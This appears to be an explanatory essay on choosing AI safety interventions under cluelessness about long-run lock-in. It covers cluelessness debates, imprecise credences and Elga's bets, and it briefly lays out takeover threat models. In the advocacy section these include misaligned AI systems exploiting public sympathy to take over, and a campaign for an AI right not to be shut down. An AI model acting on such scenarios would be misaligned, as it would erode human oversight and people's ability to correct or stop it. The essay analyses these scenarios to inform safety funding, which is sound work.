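# Choosing AI safety interventions when their long-run effect on lock-in could be good or bad

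## The decision and why its long-run sign is hard to settle

An AI safety intervention is an action meant to make the development of artificial intelligence (AI) go better, such as funding research, campaigning for a law or taking a job at an AI company. An intervention can lower one risk and raise another. Some of its effects may last a very long time, because advanced AI could help whoever controls it lock in their own values or institutions. Anyone choosing among interventions therefore needs some view of consequences that nobody can yet observe. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can form a reasonable view of such consequences, and what to do if nobody can.

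A funder with one large grant to make could pay for safety research, pay for a campaign for stricter laws on the most capable AI systems, or keep the money for later. The research could help engineers keep a powerful system under control, but it could also make a company confident enough to deploy that system too soon, or give a government with terrible aims a more dependable tool. The campaign could slow a reckless race, but the resulting law could leave very few people in control of the technology. Lock-in may happen while she keeps the money, even though waiting looks cautious. Each option could make a bad and lasting outcome more likely or less likely. She can learn how many researchers the grant would employ and how many legislators the campaign might win over, and still not know whether the long-run effect would be good or bad.

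### The terms, and a small calculation

Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a set of ruling values or institutions, that becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. The funder wants to know the sign of each intervention, that is, whether its total effect is positive or negative compared with not acting. Since she cannot know the total effect, she has to work with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

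Suppose that the research grant has only two possible outcomes. If it helps, the world is 100 units better than it would have been without the grant. If it backfires, the world is 50 units worse. With a credence of 0.6 that it helps, the expected value is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 60 − 20 = +40.

With a credence of 0.3, the same sum gives 30 − 35 = −5, and the sign changes at a credence of one third. The grant has a robust sign if its sign stays the same under every set of estimates the funder's evidence allows. This is true if her evidence rules out every credence below 0.5, but not if it leaves open anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The difficulty is that she has no good reason to choose 0.6 over 0.3.

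### Why lasting effects dominate the total

The uncertain sign matters because lock-in makes the long-run effect the largest part of the total value. Suppose the research grant is certain to bring 10 units of near-term benefit, and a good lock-in is a million units better than a bad one. If the grant changes the probability of the good lock-in by 0.01 percentage points, the expected long-run effect is 100 units in either direction. The total expected value is then +110 if the grant raises the probability and −90 if it lowers it, so the long-run effect determines the sign of the total.

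This reasoning lies behind longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions matter most, or at least a great deal, when deciding what to do. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, holds that on any reasonable assignment of probabilities, nearly all the difference in expected value between two acts comes from possible long-term outcomes. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That estimate depends on adding up welfare across everyone who will ever live and giving later welfare the same weight as present welfare. A funder who discounted the future at 1% a year would value a benefit a thousand years away at roughly one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, so the far future would count for almost nothing in her calculations. Mogensen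 notes that most philosophers reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later.

Rejecting longtermism does not fully remove the difficulty. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory treats the goodness of consequences as one important consideration among others, so doubt about consequences also troubles people who think other things matter. A lock-in could also begin within the lifetime of people now alive, who would have to live under it.

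### Lenman's objection

Earlier philosophers hoped that remote effects would fade. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the differences between the effects of two acts shrink with time, and in 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the last ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. A lock-in, by definition, does not fade. Greaves argues that even trivial acts have effects that do not fade. Someone who stops to help an old woman across a road delays other pedestrians by a few seconds. Some of them would have conceived a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which child they conceive. The consequences of stopping to help then include everything that child later does and the absence of everything the other possible child would have done.

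In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised an objection to consequentialism, the view that the goodness of an act's consequences alone determines whether the act is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* explains that acts affecting which people come to exist typically have huge and untraceable ramifications. Many of the most morally significant acts directly affect who comes to exist, and a great many small acts are among the causes of acts that do. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total, so a theory that judges acts by all their consequences can hardly tell us what to do. Mogensen illustrates the worry with a story passed on by a German priest, whose older colleague had said that as a boy he saved another child from drowning in the Danube, and that the child was Adolf Hitler.

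Unforeseen good and bad effects generally don't cancel each other out. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to make this point. If each unforeseen effect adds or subtracts one unit with equal chance, independently of the others, the typical distance of the running total from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, it is about 80 units, easily enough to outweigh a foreseen benefit of one or two.

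In reply to Lenman, *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown 2014) argues on statistical grounds that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so good reason to follow them. That argument suits acts that people repeat often enough to show a pattern, but the funder is trying to influence an event that may happen only once, and she has few earlier cases to learn from. Another reply, which borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, separates the question of what matters from whether anyone can track it. This may save consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help the funder, who already agrees that the consequences matter and wants to know what they are.

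### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves's own answer to Lenman begins from the difference between how an act will in fact turn out and how it looks in expectation. She concedes that nobody can have a credence much above 50% that one act will actually turn out better than another. But a decision needs only expected values. Imagine a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Some chain of accidents might lead from helping the old woman to the dictator's birth, and an equally plausible chain might lead there from walking past her. If the two chains deserve equal credence, the dictator's contribution to the difference in expected value is

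(probability if I help − probability if I walk past) × value of the outcome = 0.

The same holds for every other effect of this sort. The agent has no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour either act, so the agent can compare the acts by their foreseeable effects alone. This is simple cluelessness, which Greaves considers harmless.

Greaves's argument depends on some version of the Principle of Indifference, the rule that we should give equal credence to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the rule, and in its unrestricted form it does produce contradictions. For example, if someone knows only that I will take a book from my shelf and that each cover has a single colour, the rule gives a credence of one half in red if they divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if they divide them into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the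 unrestricted rule is false but thinks that some narrower rule must be true, because without one we could not justify a credence of one half in heads for a coin we know nothing about, and doctors could not draw conclusions from medical trials, whose statistics rely on a similar assumption about what to believe before the trial. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the narrower rule.

The funder faces complex cluelessness, which Greaves describes by three conditions: we have some reasons to think that the less foreseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, we have some reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

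Her example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with a given amount of time or money. Charity evaluators rank the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, very highly, mainly because of estimates of how many young children's deaths the nets prevent. Saving those children adds people to the population directly, but it may lead parents to have fewer children. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good, and Mogensen weighs evidence that larger populations innovate more against evidence that they strain the natural world. Privately funded nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These indirect effects could be good or bad overall, and they could outweigh the benefit of the lives saved.

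The arguments on the two sides don't cancel out, because they are not symmetric. The evidence that the world is overpopulated is different from the evidence that it is underpopulated. Similarly, for the research grant, the claim that better control methods would prevent a disaster and the claim that they would make a company complacent concern different mechanisms, and each needs its own evidence. The funder also can't simply put both at 50%. As Greaves says, no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

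*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between the two problems fails and that cluelessness is more serious than she believes. The dispute matters little to the funder, because if the paper is right, she still has a problem with her grant and also has one with small everyday acts.

Greaves raises a more important doubt about her own argument. The three conditions also describe a government deciding whether to go to war, a student choosing a degree and a couple wondering whether to have children. People make such choices on incomplete evidence and somewhat arbitrarily, and most of them are not paralysed. Greaves allows that it may be right for a rational agent to just settle on credences and maximise expected value, with no special problem left over. But the comparison is a little too comforting, because a student who picks the wrong degree usually finds out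 and can often change course, whereas a lock-in removes the chance to correct the mistake. This makes an error more serious but doesn't help the funder avoid one.

### From charities to AI safety

Greaves presented the later part of her paper as tentative, but Mogensen drew a firmer conclusion in a working paper that has since appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which by one evaluator's estimate saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant one wish to a seriously ill child. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about the impartial good (the good of everyone, counted equally) need not prefer the malaria charity, if the evidence supports only a range of probabilities and a permissive decision rule called maximality is correct. He doesn't recommend Make-A-Wish either.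 He admits that he cannot prove that a rational person's range of probabilities must be wide enough, and that much of his case rests on intuition, so a reader who finds the intuition weak need not accept his conclusion.

Mogensen also considers work aimed directly at the long-run future, including efforts to spread awareness of the dangers of AI. He argues that we lack good evidence that these efforts achieve their aims, so they may not escape the problem even though they target the effects that dominate the total.

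Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took the point further in 2025 in a series of four core posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He starts from unawareness, meaning that we have thought of many relevant futures only in outline or not at all. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) concludes that once we allow for such futures, we cannot compare the expected values of any two strategies. He applies the argument to research on keeping AI systems under control, which is close to the funder's first option.

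In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held an essay competition for replies to DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, counted 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, gave the first prize of $2,500 to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argued that an agent in this position can still rule out some options. A separate prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional contribution remains open, because the judges found the winning essays promising in places but had not significantly changed their minds. The judges were not neutral, because DiGiovanni wrote the argument, Clifton is first author of one of its background posts, and Mogensen had made his own case for cluelessness years before. Their verdict is fair evidence that nobody produced a refutation the argument's best-informed defenders would accept,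 but weaker evidence that no good refutation exists.

### The steps of the task

The funder still has a grant to decide on. Her work falls into these steps:

1. Trace how each option could make good and bad lock-ins more or less likely.
2. State her beliefs about those effects, as single probabilities or as ranges.
3. Test whether the sign survives reasonable changes in the estimates.
4. Allow for consequences that nobody has thought of.
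5. Apply a decision rule where the estimates disagree, and compare the options across many scenarios.
6. Consider whether to wait, learn more or spread the money.
7. Decide what else can guide her if she cannot compare the total effects.

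## Tracing how an intervention can push lock-in in both directions

Before tracing how a grant affects lock-in, the funder needs to understand how lock-in could happen. Nobody has permanently fixed the future so far, because rulers die, their heirs want other things, and rivals or new inventions upset the order they leave behind. People who worry about lock-in think advanced AI could remove most of these sources of change.

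### How advanced AI could make values last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the argument at length in *AGI and Lock-In*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Its goals exist as digital data, which a computer can copy exactly. An institution that keeps many copies and regularly compares them can use ordinary error correction to find and repair damaged ones, so the goals need not decay with age. Such an institution could pursue the same goals for as long as nothing outside it was strong enough to destroy it.

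William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how AGI could make a constitution permanent. A country or alliance that dominated the world could train an AGI to enforce its constitution and make every military and police robot answer to that AGI. It could store copies of the AGI in several places and, as the working copies learned and changed, reload the original from time to time to check that they still held to the constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to trust them.

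MacAskill adds several other routes to lock-in. A dictator who could upload his mind, or train a close imitation of it, would not have to die, and could fill his government and army with copies of himself. A regime that could design its citizens could make them approve of it, so it would not need to watch them. Rivals might also stop causing change. If attackers can't take a star system from whoever holds it, the first division of space among settlers could last indefinitely, even without a world government.

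These technologies don't all have to exist at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. How far the process goes depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. Suppose the government has a 90% chance of getting through each period. It needs seven periods to last a thousand years, and its chance of doing so is

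0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

Lasting a million years takes 17 periods, and the chance falls to about 0.17. But if the government also halves the risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 0.81. Permanent lock-in therefore needs a risk that keeps shrinking.

Finnveden and his co-authors define a feature of the world as locked in when only a few of the many ways it could once have turned out in the long run still have a serious probability. Society can go on changing within that narrower range. This definition suits the funder because she can describe an intervention's effect as a shift in probabilities.

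MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI takeover. In a shorter piece, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI drives very rapid further progress in AI, begins within ten years. He presents both figures as his own judgements.

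### Whether a lock-in would really last

When MacAskill published *What We Owe The Future*, the economist Robin Hanson criticized an earlier version of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He points out that immortality does not keep values the same. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, and their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it degrades over time. He also argues that immortality does not produce a takeover, since immortals could compete with one another. Hanson thinks the argument needs an AI system that quickly gets far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He adds that any power ruling Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

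The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because the original version of an AGI could be reloaded and asked whether its successors have betrayed it, and a firm can't do this with its founders. But reloading helps only if the original AGI can make sense of a world very different from the one it learned about. Copying protects an AGI's goals if they are stored apart from the rest of its thinking, like a file on a disk, but if they are spread through everything it has learned, each new lesson could shift them a little. Nobody has yet built a system that would show which is the case. The point about aliens does little to help the funder, since even a billion years of bad government is the kind of outcome she wants to avoid.

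Jedlička (2026) raises a different doubt in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where he criticises forecasts that humanity will gradually lose power. He expects people to organise, provoke counter-movements and fight over AI well before that loss is complete, so the trend may branch or reverse. He also counts lock-in among the likely social mechanisms, so his argument makes any particular lock-in harder to predict but does not make lock-in in general unlikely.

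These objections lower the stakes for the funder but don't remove them. In the earlier calculation, the long-run effect of her grant was ten times its near-term benefit. If she thinks a lock-in has only a one in ten chance of lasting, the expected long-run effect is as large as the near-term benefit. If she thinks the chance is one in two, the expected long-run effect is still five times as large.

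### Drawing the map

Her map begins with a list of attractor states, the broad long-run outcomes into which the future might settle and stay. DiGiovanni uses four in his own analysis of AI safety work:

- **Rogue:** AI systems that have taken power from humans lock in their values and then settle space.
- **Benevolent:** relatively benevolent humans do so.
- **Malevolent:** relatively malevolent humans do so.
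- **Other:** everything else, such as the destruction of civilisation, or space settlement before anyone has locked in any values.

The labels are so coarse that the same one covers rogue AI systems that turn everything they can reach into paperclips and rogue AI systems that leave humans 1% of it. "Other" also covers futures in which another civilisation replaces ours. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. With both chances at 50%, extinction leaves that region empty only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If the replacement civilisations would be as good as ours in expectation, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

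For each intervention, the funder can then work in this order:

1. Draw the intended path one link at a time, from the grant to the attractor state whose probability she wants to change.
2. Add the side effects on that same state, including any that make it more likely when she wants it less likely.
3. Add the effects on the other states. The probabilities of the four states must always sum to one, so the changes must sum to zero. If she takes two percentage points away from Rogue, she has to say where they go.

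People often skip the last step, identifying which outcome gains the probability, though it can reverse the assessment of a grant. If two percentage points move from Rogue to Benevolent, the grant looks excellent, but it may look terrible if they move to Malevolent instead. The grantmaker can wait to estimate the actual numbers until she tests whether the overall effect is good or bad.

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions for an intervention to work, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if we can be confident that the outcome it aims at is better than the one it replaces. It has implementation robustness if we can be confident that it moves the world towards that outcome without larger side effects. His diagram shows one case in which an intervention works and three in which it fails.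 The table applies these four cases to the funder's research grant, which aims to make an AI takeover less likely.

| Case | What happens in general | What happens with the research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The intervention changes its target as intended and nothing else that matters, and the change is good | Takeover becomes less likely, and a better future replaces it |
| Failure of outcome | The intervention changes its target as intended, but the change makes the future worse | Takeover becomes less likely, but the humans who stay in control lock in something worse |
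| Failure of implementation, on the target | The intervention pushes its target the wrong way | AI companies become complacent, and takeover becomes more likely |
| Failure of implementation, elsewhere | The intervention also changes something else for the worse | Takeover becomes less likely, but a great-power war with new weapons becomes more likely |

DiGiovanni warns that people easily check one kind of robustness and forget the other. For example, someone who is sure that takeover would be terrible may fund any project labeled "safety" without checking its side effects. An intervention with side effects can still be good overall, DiGiovanni notes, if the side effects are themselves good or the intended benefit outweighs them.

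### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Better methods are meant to produce AI systems that don't seize power, so that humans still control the future. The best argument for this research is that good outcomes seem to need it no matter who is in charge. If nobody can get a powerful AI system to do what they want, it hardly matters how wise or kind its builders were.

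Some side effects could make takeover more likely. An AI system that follows instructions is a better product, so alignment research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, began partly as safety research and later helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. This is good evidence that safety research can speed up development, but much weaker evidence of how much time the method saved, because companies might have found it anyway. Besides the danger of complacency, DiGiovanni mentions that a popular research area may draw people away from more useful work.

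The effects on other attractor states may matter more. MacAskill's account of how a constitution could be made permanent begins with aligning an AGI, and a would-be dictator would have little use for an AGI that nobody can direct. Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, but a ruler with fully obedient AI systems would not need them. Successful alignment research could therefore make Rogue less likely but Malevolent more likely.

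The early links in the chain raise hard questions, but these are mostly about degree (how much safer and how much faster). People disagree more deeply about the last link, from humans controlling AI to a better future. MacAskill points out that anyone who thinks takeover is bad for the long run is claiming that a civilisation of AI systems would be worse than one under human control. He suspects that most readers believe this, but he sees no strong reason to have a view on that comparison and none on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. DiGiovanni is more doubtful, because humans and AI systems might differ in how much they reflect before locking in their values, or in how willing they are to cooperate, and he can't tell whether these differences favour human or AI control overall.

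A funder who thinks that almost any human lock-in beats almost any AI lock-in can worry less about obedience and more about speed. A funder who fears a human tyrant as much as a rogue AI should ask what the research would let an AI system's owner do. MacAskill expects advanced technology to let leaders prevent internal rebellion unless someone deliberately limits that ability. AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power would be one such limit, and the second funder could support research on them instead of general work on making systems obey.

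### Centralising AI development

Centralising AI development means moving the most advanced work into one project, perhaps under a government or an alliance, or giving one body authority over all such projects. The aim is to reduce competition. With no rival close behind, developers can test a system before they release it, so AI takeover and a war over who leads both become less likely. This argument is stronger if AI improves very quickly. MacAskill thinks that in an intelligence explosion even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage, and a country that expected to fall behind would have good reason to cut corners or even attack.

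MacAskill's essay also contains the best argument against centralising. With a single project, anyone who wants to seize power has only one project to take over. MacAskill thinks that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator can avoid hearing opposing arguments and doesn't need to bargain with people whose moral views differ. Even a world government without a dictator would have no competitors to push it to change. Supporters of a central project may promise that it will be temporary, but a group with ten years of secure power could reach lock-in escape velocity by using those years to secure many more.

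The historical evidence for this fear is mixed. MacAskill gives several examples of people in power trying to entrench their beliefs. The thirteenth-century crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. But Mary's policy collapsed because she died. These cases are good evidence that rulers will try to make their values last, but they give the funder little evidence about whether rulers would succeed with tools that remove death and disloyalty as obstacles. The claim about dictators' personalities is also limited, because it concerns people who fight their way to absolute power, and a public project might at first appoint managers of a different kind.

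Hanson warned in 2022 that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values could also lock them in, and he complained that MacAskill had ignored this risk. That complaint no longer applies, because the 2025 essay counts world institutions among the things that could make values persist. The two still disagree about what would happen if nobody limited competition. Hanson thinks competition may also make values converge, but much more slowly, while MacAskill argued in his book that the ideologies with the greatest military power would eventually suppress the rest.

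People disagree about whether a single project would lead to a single ruler. Centralising would mainly give safety work more time if courts, legislatures and other governments could still check the project once it controlled the world's most powerful technology. Otherwise, it would replace the danger of a race with the danger of a coup. The funder also has to compare centralising with what would happen without it. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others in any case. If he is right, centralising may affect who holds power more than how concentrated it becomes. A law that slows AI development could also concentrate power if only a few companies can afford to comply.

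### Advocacy for the moral status of AI systems

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Advocates for the moral status of AI systems want people to consider that some of these systems may have experiences, and to treat them accordingly. They hope that public concern will lead to laws and company policies that reduce atrocities against beings that can suffer. Lock-in makes the possible benefit very large. MacAskill thinks that the vast majority of the beings we create will probably be AI, that their makers will be able to choose their preferences, and that the power to design minds could entrench whatever moral norms prevail at the time. If people then believe that AI systems lack moral status, the mistake could affect most of the beings who ever live. DiGiovanni mentions another possible benefit, that misaligned AI systems may cooperate more with people who treat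 them well.

The best argument on the other side is that sympathy for AI systems could weaken safeguards. To control an AI system, developers may have to watch it constantly, deceive it in tests, retrain it when they dislike its behaviour and shut it down. Much of this looks cruel if the public comes to see the system as a person. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that misaligned AI systems could exploit this sympathy to take over, in which case a campaign to protect AI systems would make Rogue more likely.

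There is hardly any evidence to decide between these arguments. DiGiovanni asks readers to suppose that it is hard to tell which AI systems can have good or bad experiences, that most people favour strict control of AI but would change their minds if they saw these systems as persons, and that misaligned systems respond well to good treatment. Under these assumptions, he thinks any honest estimate of how advocacy compares with doing nothing would be highly imprecise.

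The takeover story and the hopeful story each depend on three conditions, which are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. The takeover story needs a dangerous AI system, a public that sympathises with it and safeguards that depend on public support. The hopeful story needs some AI systems to have experiences, the campaign to change how people treat them, and the new norms to survive until values are locked in. Some readers will find the takeover story far-fetched because it needs all three of its conditions, but the same objection applies to the hopeful story, so the funder should be equally strict with both.

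People disagree mostly about whether sympathy for AI systems would weaken safeguards, and that depends heavily on what advocates ask for. For example, a campaign asking companies to keep copies of retired AI systems need not interfere with control of the systems still in use. A campaign for a legal right not to be shut down would remove an important safeguard. Someone who finds the second campaign too risky could still support the first.

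### Signs of an incomplete map

A map that lists only intended effects merely describes the plan. Grant proposals often contain little else, because applicants want funding. To find unintended effects, the funder can go back over each link and ask who would gain from the change, who would lose, and what each of them would then do. For example, an AI company that gains a new safety method may use it to release a product earlier, and a government that loses a race may try to steal the winner's technology.

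She should be just as suspicious of a map on which every side effect points the same way, and pessimists can draw such maps as easily as optimists. Jedlička finds this pattern in two accounts of gradual AI risk, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Jedlička objects that both accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would limit it, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He doesn't show that the opposition would win, and a political struggle over AI could itself do harm. But people who are losing their jobs and political voice usually do something about it, and a forecast should include their response.

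The funder can apply the same test to her research grant. If her map shows harmful side effects, such as complacent companies, faster development and obedient armies, she should look just as hard for helpful ones. The grant might inspire other people to work on safety, or the researchers might discover that a popular method doesn't work and persuade a company to delay a release. If she finds no harmful side effects, she should show the map to someone who opposes the grant.

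## Stating beliefs as single probabilities or as ranges

Once the funder has drawn her map, she has to say how likely she thinks each link is. She can give a single probability, such as 0.5, or an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6. The two can lead to different decisions, even when only one link is uncertain.

### Jane's job offer

An AI company has offered Jane a job on its safety team. She is confident that speeding up AI development would be bad, because people would have less time to make powerful systems safe, and that slowing it down would be good. But she can't tell which of these the job would do. Her work might make the company's products reliable enough to sell sooner, or she might find faults that delay them. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a speed-up be worth −10 and a slow-down +10, compared with turning the job down, and leave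 out every other effect. If p is her credence that the job would speed AI up, the expected value of taking it is

−10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 20p.

A credence of 0.5 gives an expected value of 0, while the range from 0.4 to 0.6 gives expected values from +2 to −2. The difference matters when Jane learns of a small extra benefit, such as training a junior researcher, which is worth 0.1.

| Jane's credence in a speed-up | Expected value of the job | With the extra benefit | What she can conclude |
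|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | +1 | +1.1 | Taking the job is better |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | The options are equally good until the extra benefit makes the job better |
| 0.55 | −1 | −0.9 | Taking the job is worse |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −2 to +2 | −1.9 to +2.1 | She can't rank the options, with or without the extra benefit |

With the range, taking the job and turning it down are incomparable: neither is better, and they are not exactly equal. Jane therefore needs a separate rule for choosing between them. If they were exactly equal, any added benefit would make one option better, as it does at 0.5.

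Jane gives a range because she has reasons for a higher number and reasons for a lower one, and she doesn't know how to weigh them. She doesn't mean it as a margin of error with the correct number somewhere inside it. She also doesn't regard every number in the range as equally plausible. If she did, she could average them to get 0.5, and the expected value would again be 0. But that result would depend on where she had put the ends of the range. A range from 0.4 to 0.7 averages 0.55, which would make the job look bad.

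### Building a representor

A range summarizes a representor, which is the set of probability distributions that together represent someone's imprecise beliefs. Each distribution gives every claim one exact probability, and Jane's representor contains all the distributions that her evidence leaves open. The representor is like a committee whose members all have exact opinions, and Jane believes only what they all accept. The philosopher Mahtani lists versions of the idea of using ranges that go back to one John Maynard Keynes published in 1921.

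The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* points out that upper and lower bounds omit some of the information in a set of distributions. Jane's credence that the job would speed AI up runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and so does her credence that it would slow AI down. Someone who saw only these ranges might combine 0.6 with 0.6, which is impossible because the two probabilities must sum to one. Every distribution in her set that gives 0.6 to a speed-up gives 0.4 to a slow-down. Likewise, the funder's changes to the probabilities of her four attractor states must sum to zero within each distribution.

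Jane could build her representor like this:

1. State the claim so that someone could in principle check it. "The job speeds up AI" might become "the company releases its next three models earlier if I join than if it hires the next candidate".
2. List the evidence, such as how often the safety team has delayed a release and whether managers can overrule it.
3. Drop the distributions that don't fit the evidence.
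4. Write down the reason for each bound and what she would have to learn to move it.
5. When new evidence arrives, update every distribution separately by the ordinary rules of probability and collect the results.

She might set her upper bound at 0.6 because the safety team has twice blocked a release, and her lower bound at 0.4 because customers have told the company that they buy its products for their reliability. If she can't give a reason for a bound, she should reconsider it.

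Nobody can follow the third step literally. Suppose Jane wants to predict a coin's flips and starts with every possible opinion about it. One opinion is equivalent to having already seen the coin land heads once and tails once, so after 100 heads in a row, the probability of another head is 101/102, or about 0.99. Another is equivalent to having seen heads once and tails 9,999 times, so after the same 100 heads, the probability is 101/10,100, or 0.01. However many heads she sees, the probability will still be near zero under some opinion in the set, so her range hardly narrows. To learn anything, she has to leave out the opinions that change most slowly with evidence from the start, and she can do that only by judgement.

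The bounds need the most care near the credence at which the sign changes, which for Jane is 0.5. With a range from 0.3 to 0.49, the expected value runs from +4 to +0.2, so the job is good on every distribution. Raising the upper bound to 0.51 adds a distribution with an expected value of −0.2, so the sign is no longer robust. If Jane badly wants the job, she can make the sign positive just by leaving out the few distributions that give a negative value. She can also hide a sign by being too modest. If her evidence supports 0.3 to 0.45, the job is worth between +1 and +4, but stretching the upper bound to 0.6 as a precaution makes the choice look impossible to assess. A range from 0 to 1 would hide the sign whatever her evidence supported. Jane should therefore fix her bounds before she works out the expected value, so that she can't adjust them to get the answer she wants.

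### Why weak evidence might call for a range

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) rejects ranges but explains clearly why people find them attractive. He compares three kinds of evidence. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, your credence in heads next time should be very close to 0.83. If someone asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, you know almost nothing, but your credence should clearly be near 0.5. In the third case, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It isn't clear how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. You have no statistics about such people and no symmetry to appeal to, so 0.18, 0.54 and 0.91 all seem equally hard to defend.

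Several philosophers whom Elga quotes conclude that no exact number is right in such a case. James M. Joyce holds that sharp degrees of belief are psychologically unrealistic, but his main reason for avoiding them is that imprecise credences are the proper response to unspecific evidence. Isaac Levi thinks an exact judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even for someone with a clear head. On this view, a faster computer would not help you find an exact number for the bag, because the evidence is too unspecific to support one. Jane's evidence about the job looks more like the bag than the coin, because she has never seen the company both with and without her.

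The small extra benefit in the table gives another reason to use ranges. If Jane's credence were exactly 0.5, the benefit of training one junior researcher would be enough to decide her career. Most people in her position would find that absurd, because they are too unsure about the main effect for such a small benefit to matter. Their reaction makes sense if their credence is a range, but would be a mistake if it were exactly 0.5. A defender of single numbers can answer that the reaction is about whether to investigate further before deciding. If Jane had to choose today and couldn't learn more, it would be strange for her to ignore the only clear advantage she could see.

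If Jane accepts the range but bets on its midpoint, her answer can depend on when she takes the midpoint. Suppose the job speeds AI up if her work helps the company release products sooner and its rivals then hurry to catch up, and otherwise slows AI down. She gives the first event a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and gives the second the same range, conditional on the first. If she multiplies first, the chance of a speed-up runs from 0.25 to 0.81, with a midpoint of 0.53, and the job has an expected value of −0.6. If she takes the midpoints first, the chance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the expected value is +0.2. Her evidence is the same in both cases and gives her no reason to prefer either order.

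### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection to ranges concerns action. He imagines someone who cares only about money and whose credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 0.1 to 0.8. He offers her two bets, one straight after the other, and tells her about both in advance:

- **Bet A:** she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

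Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, so Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both. Someone with a single credence p never has reason to refuse both, because at least one bet always has a positive expected value. Bet A's is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and Bet B's is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 0.4. For the person with the range, Bet A is worth between −$5 and +$12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and +$10. Each bet seems optional on its own, so she may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

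Elga looks for a rule that would prevent this and rejects every candidate. If the bettor uses the midpoint of her range, 0.45, she has to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. Someone who thinks her evidence is too weak for an exact credence should find an exact price just as suspicious. She could instead narrow her range to between 0.6 and 0.8 when she refuses Bet A, and so accept Bet B, but then she would become more confident of rain merely because she turned down a bet. She could also decide that refusing Bet A commits her to taking Bet B. Elga objects that Bet B pays the same whether or not she was offered Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

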